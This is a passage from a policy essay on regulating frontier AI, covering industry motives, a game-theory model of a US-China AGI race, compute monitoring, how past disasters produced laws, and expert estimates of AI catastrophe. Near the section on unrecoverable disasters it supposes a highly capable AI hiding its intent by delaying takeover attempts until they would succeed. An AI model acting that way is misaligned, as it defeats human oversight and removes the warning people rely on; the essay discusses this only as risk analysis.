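Sacks also says that developers who want to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability works poorly when the damage could exceed everything a developer owns. A developer that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals, so one that sincerely wants to slow down would have good reason to want a rule that binds them all.

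The industry's behaviour fits the capture theory only partly. If frontier rules mainly protected established companies, OpenAI should want them too, yet its president is one of the largest donors to the network fighting them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but told them in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Apparently he did not think a licence would do much to protect OpenAI from competitors. Still, a single company can gain from rules that match its existing practices and burden everyone else, and Anthropic may be in that position.

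The best evidence about a company's motives would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. A self-serving company would resist exemptions for small competitors, push for standards copied from its own procedures, and lose interest in rules that threatened its own release dates. A sincere one would accept exemptions for companies whose models pose little danger, and would let outside inspectors block its own models. Anthropic's response to a higher threshold or a revenue exemption would therefore be useful evidence of its motives. Its political spending is much weaker evidence, because either kind of company might spend the money. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge.

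A law's effects also matter more than its supporters' motives. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but that doesn't settle whether the laws reduced drinking. If a testing requirement makes a catastrophe less likely, a company's profit from it is no reason to reject it, though the bill should be checked for clauses that keep competitors out without making anyone safer. Companies are also asking the federal government to preempt state laws, and that request deserves the same suspicion.

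### Restraint and the race with China

Countries face a version of the same problem. If the United States slows its developers, it holds itself back, while China can carry on and still enjoy some of the added safety. Officials in Washington take this argument seriously. In 2026 President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on federal evaluation of frontier models, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The order he issued in June made the evaluations voluntary.

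Koonin describes regulation that slows only the West as "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He compares it with climate agreements, under which identifiable groups at home pay immediately for distant benefits that other countries share whether or not they cut emissions. He expects AI agreements to be even less stable, because leading in AI also brings military power. Democracies would also find it harder to cheat, because outsiders can see what their laboratories do.

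Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to argue that the danger of a disaster would not hold two rival countries back, however large the danger and even though both would lose. ("Preemption" here means moving before a rival, not overriding state laws.) In the model, the countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

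Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *q* the chance that the AI is safe, and *D* the loss that each country suffers if it isn't. In the simplest case, the first country to deploy takes the whole prize. The expected payoffs are:

- for the country that deploys first, *qV − (1 − q)D − I*
- for the country that comes second, *−(1 − q)D*

The term *(1 − q)D* appears in both lines because an unsafe AGI would ruin both countries, whoever built it. A country decides whether it would rather be first by subtracting one payoff from the other. The term then cancels, leaving *qV − I*, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

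For example, suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, the cost is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 90%, and a disaster would cost each country $1 trillion. The first country to deploy can expect to lose $20 billion and the second $100 billion, so going first is better by $80 billion even though it loses money. If the disaster would cost each country $10 trillion instead, the expected losses are $920 billion and $1,000 billion, and going first is still better by $80 billion.

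With the original figures, a country prefers going first to coming second once the prize reaches about $11 billion, but it can expect to profit from going first only if the prize exceeds $122 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A costlier disaster widens this range by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one. If both countries' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds $233 billion.

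### Does the danger really cancel out?

The calculation compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, if both countries waited, each would get zero, which is better than losing $20 billion. A country that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too, and a larger *D* strengthens its reason to do so. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a higher cost of war does discourage a first strike. But in the nuclear calculation, a country that holds back gets about zero because the peace continues. If the countries racing to build AGI have the same option, *D* matters to them as well.

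Tan argues that the race has already begun, so each country should assume its rival will deploy. In a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this result but argues that it applies only before the race starts. That seems too strong, because even during a race a government can learn that its rival is also hesitating. Tan's model does show that fear of the rival can be enough to make both countries deploy when both would rather wait.

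Racing also makes sense only if the harm would fall on both countries equally. If the trillion-dollar loss fell only on the country that deployed, going first would still cost it an expected $20 billion, but coming second would cost nothing, so it would hold back. An AI accident that only just met California's definition of a catastrophe could easily stay within one country. The race is therefore a better excuse for ignoring the risk of extinction, which would affect both countries, than for ignoring smaller catastrophes.

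The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. This is hard to reconcile with Koonin's claim that AI methods are public and that anyone can copy an AI model in seconds, because a loser who can copy the winner will get part of the prize. If the second country got 40% of the prize, the advantage of going first in the example would shrink from $80 billion to $8 billion.

However, different beliefs about safety can make the race worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. The expected loss from disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the advantage of going first rises from $80 billion to $130 billion. Tan calls the extra $50 billion a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the country most afraid of catastrophe may also hurry the most. If the country instead thought its rival's AGI had a 99% chance of being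 safe, it would rather let the rival go first, but governments seldom have that much confidence in their rivals.

Tan suggests several ways to change the payoffs. One is a penalty that falls only on the country that deploys unsafely. The penalty would have to be *2D*, or $2 trillion in the example, to align that country's decision with the interests of both countries. Tan admits that nobody could put up collateral on that scale, though smaller sums would help. In his equation, the penalty applies only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas in his text the developer forfeits its deposit simply for deploying without a safety certificate. A guaranteed forfeit would be much more powerful, and in the example anything over $80 billion would remove the advantage of going first. But no authority exists above the United States and China to collect it.

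Sharing the prize would also work if the winner promised the loser about 48% of it, but a winner as dominant as the model assumes could break that promise.

### Can anyone check?

Mutual restraint is much easier if each country can see what the other is doing. Reliable monitoring would let the leading country take its time while its rival was far behind, though Tan warns that it could also set off a sprint if it showed that the rival was close.

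Koonin doubts that such monitoring is possible. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count fissile material. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI training gives off no comparable signal, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Koonin concludes that a government can supervise developers at home but cannot control what developers build elsewhere. He also warns that a laboratory could move abroad if it disliked its supervisors.

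This argument is strongest for models that are already easy to build. Koonin says a credit card and a cloud account are enough, but a frontier training run needs a vast number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies make those chips, so inspectors could count them. Tan proposes hardware monitoring and independent audits. Neither would be foolproof, because inspectors might find the chips without learning what they were computing, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Monitoring might slow a race at the frontier for some years, but it could not permanently prevent a capability from spreading.

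Koonin himself favours some rules, including narrow international agreements on issues such as the use of AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. At home, he would require frontier developers to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which could demand fixes. Requirements like these need not take much time from a developer that already runs the tests. The race with China is therefore a poor argument against making developers report what went wrong in testing, although it is a serious argument against holding back a frontier model for a year.

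## How disasters lead to laws

A disaster removes some of the obstacles to a safety law, since it leaves victims who can organise and damage that voters can see. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. These events range from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, to the publication of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy meatpacking plants and made it easier to pass the American food and drug law of 1906.

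Usually, a disaster makes harm visible and public attention rises. Someone who already has a proposal presents it as the remedy, legislators vote while the public is still watching, and then attention fades. Political scientists broadly accept this outline but disagree about which step matters most.

### Events, proposals and attention

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop more or less separately. Major change becomes possible when all three line up, in what Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one. Windows are short, so somebody has to have a proposal ready.

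In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful, or a sign of greater harm to come, and that affects a particular place or group. The public and officials also learn of it at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to play down. Even so, Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it.

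Public attention to a problem does not last. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public ignores a problem, then discovers it with alarm and feels confident of solving it. In his account, people then lose interest, partly because they learn what a solution would cost and whom it would inconvenience.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found long periods in which a small circle of officials, companies and experts controlled a policy. Outsiders left them alone as long as the subject had a good image. Once the image worsened, new committees, courts and campaigners got involved, and policy changed quickly before becoming stable again.

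Downs and the later writers differ most over what remains after public interest fades. Downs expected most problems to outlast that interest, though he allowed that agencies created at its peak might keep working. Baumgartner and Jones thought such institutions could reshape a policy for decades. They also doubted that change needs a single dramatic event, since an issue's public image can worsen gradually. Kingdon's account gives people who want AI laws a reason to draft bills now, and Downs's gives them a reason to have those bills create a permanent agency. Changing the public image of AI would matter more if Baumgartner and Jones are right.

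### Sulfanilamide, 1937

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a popular antibacterial drug. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous. Nobody at the company had tested the mixture for safety, and no law required a test. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) reports that 71 adults and 34 children died, while the official total was 107.

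The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. Fewer than six gallons had caused all the deaths, and at that rate the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000 people. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the product was that "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 law since 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that they had settled most of their bitter disagreements by 1937, but Congress had stalled. Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, quickly brought the poisonings to Congress's attention, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. President Roosevelt signed the new act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths came to light. *Food and drug legislation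 in the New Deal* documents the five-year struggle between interest groups that the act ended.

The poisonings also changed the bill. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, the agency's goals earlier in the decade included food standards, factory inspections, a ban on false medical claims, and control over advertising and cosmetics. Copeland added the best-known clause only after the deaths. It required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed sales to begin after 60 days if the agency did not object. Congress might well have passed some version of the act without the disaster, since so much was already settled, but probably not the safety clause.

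### Thalidomide, 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959, mainly over their prices. The bill he introduced in April 1961 would have required proof that drugs worked and forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed most of it.

Meanwhile, doctors in other countries had been prescribing a sedative called thalidomide to pregnant women. It damaged about 10,000 babies, many born with malformed limbs. Its West German maker withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused since 1960 to approve it without better evidence of safety. The company seeking approval had nevertheless given it to doctors for trials, and the FDA traced 17 affected births.

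The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page on July 15, 1962. The Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the article.

The 1962 amendments did not address the main failure. The 1938 act had already allowed Kelsey to keep thalidomide off the market because it lacked safety data. The amendments required companies to prove that drugs were effective because that requirement was in Kefauver's bill. They also required FDA approval before any sale and tightened the rules for trials, a change that was relevant to the American cases. Kefauver's patent licensing proposal, which was meant to solve the problem he had started with, was never restored.

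Kelsey also received public credit, which officials who prevent disasters rarely get, and Kennedy gave her a medal. Americans could see what she had prevented because it had happened in Germany. A mayor who builds a levee has no such comparison, and most governments that regulate AI would not have one either, because a popular model reaches much of the world within days of its release.

*History of Federal Regulation* lists many other major American drug laws, some of which passed without any famous disaster. One was the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Its beneficiaries, patients and manufacturers, were organised. A disaster matters more in what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, where only the opponents are organised.

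### How quickly laws follow

| Disaster | Harm becomes known | New rules | Delay | Already drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 months | A bill from 1933, without the safety clause |
| Thalidomide | November 1961 abroad, July 1962 in most American news | October 1962 | 11 months or 3 months | Kefauver's bill of 1961 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident | April 1986 | Two treaties, September 1986 | 5 months | International guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
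| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | March 1989 | August 1990 | 17 months | Oil-spill liability bills since the 1970s |

The delay is much longer when measured from the first draft of each law. Congress took five years to pass the 1938 act and about fifteen to pass a law on oil spills. These cases all ended in new rules, so they show how fast governments can respond but not how likely they are to do so.

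The treaties that followed the Chernobyl disaster require countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents and set out how other countries can help. Countries agreed on them quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. By comparison, countries spent nine years negotiating the main treaty on the law of the sea, though that subject is far more complicated.

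### Most disasters change little

Looking only at laws that passed makes disasters seem more likely to lead to laws than they are. Suppose 100 disasters happen and 10 of them lead to laws, while two more laws pass without a disaster. Ten of the twelve laws (83%) followed a disaster, but only 10% of the disasters led to a law.

The history of nuclear power is similar. *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, 2011) describes a database of nearly 75 significant nuclear accidents between 1965 and 2000, including a 1983 accident in Buenos Aires and a 1999 accident in Tokaimura, Japan, that killed two people. Yet arguments about nuclear policy nearly always return to just two accidents from that period, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

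A disaster is thought more likely to change the law if it has identifiable victims and a clear cause, and if an organised sponsor has a remedy ready. The sulfanilamide poisonings met all these conditions. So did the shooting at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut in December 2012, which killed 20 children and six staff, but four months later a proposal to widen background checks on gun buyers won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In Australia, by contrast, governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns 12 days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Meeting these conditions is therefore not enough. How well opponents have organised and how many votes they need to block a bill matter at least as much.

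A disaster must meet further conditions to produce an international agreement. Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, released little radiation and exposed faults that the United States could fix alone, so it led to no treaty. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders and clearly came from one reactor, and treaties followed. But the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which had the same top severity rating, produced only a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no enforcement powers and does not include the United States. Disputes over where the virus came from made cooperation harder.

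People drew up these lists of conditions from a few famous cases, knowing how each had ended. The lists usually include "political alignment", which can explain almost any result. They are more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting which disaster will lead to laws.

AI falls short on several of the conditions. If an automated system helped to crash a financial market, people could blame the model, the bank that used it, or somebody who had tampered with it. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of expertise and standing. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said at a 2026 conference that even harm to children from chatbots is hard to trace, partly because the conversations are private.

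The conference panel considered three shocks that might lead to regulation: cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure such as banking. Its chair, Simon MacDougall, observed that the biggest event is not always the one that brings new rules. The type of event probably matters too. A scandal about children could easily produce strict rules for chatbots but none for models that help people make biological weapons.

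### When the response misfires

After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, reformers demanded enough for everyone on board. In July 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes steamer that was already unstable, added boats and rafts high up on the ship. Three weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago and 844 people died. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight.

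Some economists think the 1962 drug amendments did harm that was harder to see. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new medicines without noticeably improving their quality. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. If Peltzman was even partly right, some patients died because the drugs they needed were never developed, and those patients are as hard to identify as the people a levee saves.

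Speed contributes to such mistakes. Legislators who must act before attention fades tend to pass whatever proposal is already written, or to forbid the exact thing that just went wrong. Waiting for a calmer moment would not help much, because that is when bills stall. Legislators would do better to examine proposals carefully before a disaster and to require a review some years after they pass.

### Did accidents stop nuclear power?

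CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that an AI disaster could lead to rules far harsher than the danger justified, as it says happened with nuclear power. It reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that after Chernobyl countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

CNAS attributes the first figure only to "statistical analysis". Both figures probably come from Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), which uses data on 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. Fuhrmann found that major accidents made countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries that had none.

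The study estimates how likely a country was to build nuclear reactors before and after each accident, adjusting for factors such as economic development and energy security. But each accident affected every country at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. The method therefore can't fully separate Chernobyl's effect from that of other worldwide changes around the same time. For instance, the price of oil had roughly halved in the months before Chernobyl, which weakened the case for building alternatives.

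The timing is a particular problem for the 72% figure. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the decline in new plants from 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. In the United States, 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, according to *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). Inflation and high interest rates had made expensive plants harder to finance, and demand for electricity was lower than expected. Baumgartner and Jones also found that press coverage had turned against nuclear power years before the accident.

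In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) studied the reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and reached a different result from Fuhrmann's. Three Mile Island had no detectable worldwide effect, while Chernobyl had one that wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The two studies measure different things, so both results could be correct for their own data, but Fuhrmann's 72% global effect looks doubtful when a reasonable change of method makes it disappear.

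Three Mile Island may still have mattered a great deal within the United States, where utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders afterwards. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky blames the accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. However, the accident is responsible for those deaths only if utilities would otherwise have kept building reactors on a huge scale, and they were already abandoning such plans before 1979.

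Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, attribute a slowdown in reactor growth to Chernobyl. After 1986, the yearly growth in operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country in democracies and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. They describe the drop as immediate, which is a reason to doubt that Chernobyl caused all of it. Reactors take many years to build, so a country where no new reactor opened in 1988 had usually stopped ordering them long before Chernobyl.

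Their evidence on lobbying is more persuasive. They tracked how individual members of Congress voted on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes, though the companies may partly have been rewarding members who were already changing their minds. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. The organised sponsor that a reform needs after a disaster may therefore be a competitor of the industry responsible.

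Politicians' interests also help to explain Sweden's response to nuclear accidents. The Three Mile Island accident in the United States did Sweden no harm, but it led to a Swedish referendum in 1980 and a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who found that the parties had called the referendum largely for short-term political reasons. Chernobyl dropped heavy fallout on Sweden, but the government did not speed up the phase-out, and the country still runs nuclear reactors.

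On the available evidence, Chernobyl probably reduced reactor construction, though nobody knows by how much, and Three Mile Island sped up a decline that had already begun. This supports part of CNAS's warning. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the fall in construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, though they say readers should not take the figure literally. They could not estimate the benefit of the meltdowns avoided. They found that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents.

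CNAS concludes that the government should take light measures now to avoid heavier ones later. The full version of its article, in Just Security, proposes expert government testing and a central system for reporting AI incidents. This argument should appeal to AI companies, because one developer's disaster could bring harsh rules on all of them. But each company would still prefer that its rivals pay for prevention.

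### Does AI need a warning shot?

A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited damage and makes a larger danger easier to believe. Many people who work on AI risk, including a few who have said they hope for a warning shot, expect governments to do nothing serious until one happens. They reason that the danger sounds like science fiction and that only real harm will persuade politicians to accept the burdens of preventing it.

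The AI researcher David Krueger finds it grim to think that governments will act only after a disaster, and argued in 2026 that no disaster is necessary. Concern about AI has grown steadily for over 15 years and very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could create the political will to stop AI development even if no system ever escaped control. Krueger thinks most people care about the danger but have not been paying attention, so open letters and minor incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, may be enough to prompt action.

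Krueger also thinks drugs and nuclear power stations are the wrong comparison, because politicians could wait for those disasters without risking their own lives. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten them too, so once they understood this, they would treat it like a possible war. Similarly, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anybody had detonated one.

Recent history partly supports Krueger. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had some of the effects of a focusing event, though it was not a disaster. The European Union's 2021 proposal for its AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT became popular. California and New York later passed their laws on frontier AI without a catastrophe. However, Krueger has in mind a halt to AI development, and legislators who will vote for disclosure rules like these may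 still refuse that.

Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging example than they seem, because governments understood the danger early and responded by racing to build the bomb. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on terms. Fear for their own lives did not make leaders give up a weapon that a rival might keep. A warning shot could fail in the same way. In Tan's model of the race between two countries, a warning shot that only raised the expected damage to both would not change either country's decision.

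Krueger's argument that politicians will protect themselves also depends on their believing that AI could kill them. Experts dispute whether it could, and a disaster is one of the few things that might settle the question. A small incident might not, because if a company contains a rogue system within hours, some people will see a narrow escape and others will see proof that the safeguards work.

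People should want proposals ready in advance whether or not they expect a warning shot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, before governments have decided to use it. In Kingdon's terms, this is a proposal prepared before a policy window opens. The Chernobyl treaties suggest that such preparation can save years.

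### Disasters nobody can learn from

After every disaster in this history, people were alive to write the new law. This would be true of any recorded history, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Past experience of learning from accidents therefore cannot show that the first accident will always be survivable.

Suppose that AI has a 9% chance each year of causing a disaster from which society can recover, and a 1% chance of causing one from which it can't. The chance that the recoverable disaster comes first is 90%. If a law then takes two years to come into force, there is a 2% chance of the unrecoverable disaster happening in the meantime. A government that waits for a disaster before legislating therefore has about an 88% chance (0.9 × 0.98) of getting its law in time, and a 12% chance that the unrecoverable disaster happens first. These probabilities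 are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that the law works perfectly.

It also assumes that the risks stay constant. As AI systems become more capable, unrecoverable disasters may become more likely relative to smaller ones. Barnett and Scher think that losing control of an AI much more capable than humans would probably mean human extinction. If such a system could judge its chances of success, it might avoid early attempts to take control that were likely to fail, and people would lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them.

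## Weighing a small or unknown chance of catastrophe

A government that wants to act before a disaster has to judge how much prevention is worth. Economists usually start with the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A rule is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth. If the chance is 5%, the rule lowers it to 4.5% and saves an expected $5 billion a year. If the chance is 1%, the rule lowers it to 0.9% and saves an expected $1 billion a year, half its cost. The rule breaks even at 2%. More generally, a rule that costs *c* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the chance of a loss *L* breaks even when the yearly probability is *c/(rL)*.

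This is convenient because a government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. But experts disagree even about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is above the threshold.

### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts rated the risks they knew best, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or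 weapons design.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. Respondents also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For 2050, the median expert's estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at most tasks by 2030.

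Estimates of extinction are older. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. That question had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly chance. The others convert as follows:

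| Event caused by AI | Who gave the estimate | Deadline | Estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities alone | Experts, 2025 | 2030 | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% | 3.9% |
| Over 10% of humanity dead, rapid progress | Experts, 2026 | 2050 | 5% | 0.2% |
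| Over 10% of humanity dead, slow progress | Experts, 2026 | 2050 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Human extinction | Experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

(The last column spreads each estimate evenly over the years, although the risk will presumably change as AI improves.)

The first two rows are above 2% and the others are far below it. But the 2% threshold assumes a loss of $1 trillion, and these events differ enormously in size. If the catastrophe in the first row did only $100 billion of damage, the rule would break even at 20% a year, so 4.7% would not justify it. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so if the same catastrophe killed a million people, the loss would be at least $10 trillion and the rule would break even at 0.2% or less.

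The third and fourth rows describe about 800 million deaths. Even at $1 million per death, the break-even probability falls to 0.0025% a year, and the slow-progress estimate is 16 times as high. The rule can therefore be easiest to justify for the least likely events, provided it would cut their probability by a tenth.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The 2026 panel gave its smaller event a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, if it happened at all. Combined with the 62%, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that might kill only 50 people. The experts in the Saeri study gave at least four of their 24 risks, each judged separately, a higher chance than that, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. They also counted intangible harms, which may account for part of the gap.

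A government also needs to know how much a rule would lower the probability, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate this. Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points, to 12%. If such a catastrophe cost the minimum of $100 billion, the measures would save an expected $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year. But each expert had to imagine what the measures were, so there is no cost to compare with that saving.

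### How people judge small risks

Voters and legislators seldom do this arithmetic, and psychologists have found that people's reactions to risk often depart from it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. People who fear AI as these participants feared the shock will want almost as much protection from a tiny risk as from a large one.

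People are also insensitive to the number of victims. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. By those medians, saving 10,000 people would merit the grant in the first case but not the second, though it would do as much good. Participants apparently judged the proportion saved more than the number. Similarly, a rule that prevents a small share of a vast AI disaster can look less worthwhile than one that prevents most of a minor accident.

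Some people treat a small enough risk as zero. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against losses of varying probability in a laboratory. When the chance of a loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups. Many people offered nothing, while others offered much more than the expected loss. If the public is divided like this, its average opinion could be sensible even though hardly anyone holds it.

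Whether a risk seems too small to bother with depends partly on the period people consider. In 1978, Slovic and colleagues told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. The second group was more favourable to wearing seat belts, although both figures describe the same danger. An official who hears that AI has a 0.2% chance per year of killing a tenth of humanity may likewise be less worried than one who hears that the chance is 5% by 2050.

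These habits can cause overreaction as well as neglect. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the following year. A government might similarly ignore AI risk for years and then, after one frightening incident, ban something much safer than its replacement.

Putting a number on the risk doesn't necessarily correct these reactions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called her outlook optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would have called it optimistic only if her estimate had been about a thousand times lower.

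### When the worst cases dominate

Calculating carefully doesn't remove every problem, because the answer can depend almost entirely on the least likely outcomes.

A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, the next one adds $1 billion and the one after that adds $100 million, so the total stays near $11 billion. But if each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, each one adds another $10 billion, and the total grows without limit. Economists call a probability distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly.

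The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that fat tails can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. He assumed that people have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from limited data. Accounting for this ignorance makes the tail fatter, even if the underlying process has a thin one. He also assumed, as economists commonly do, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Together these assumptions imply that society should give up almost anything today for slightly more security in the worst case. Weitzman didn't take that literally. He thought that analysts would have to cap the value of avoiding the worst case, and that their choice of cap could matter more than their estimates of ordinary damage. His list of other possible catastrophes included runaway computer systems.

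William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he agreed that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal. But he thought it unrealistic to assume that people's aversion to the worst case grows without limit. They would then pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of human extinction, and nobody does that for asteroids. Governments can also change course as they learn, which makes the worst outcomes less likely.

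Nordhaus was right that the calculation shouldn't produce an infinite answer, but his point about asteroids is weaker than it seems, because societies may spend too little on rare dangers for the psychological reasons above. Weitzman's first assumption fits AI better than climate, since climate scientists at least have temperature records.

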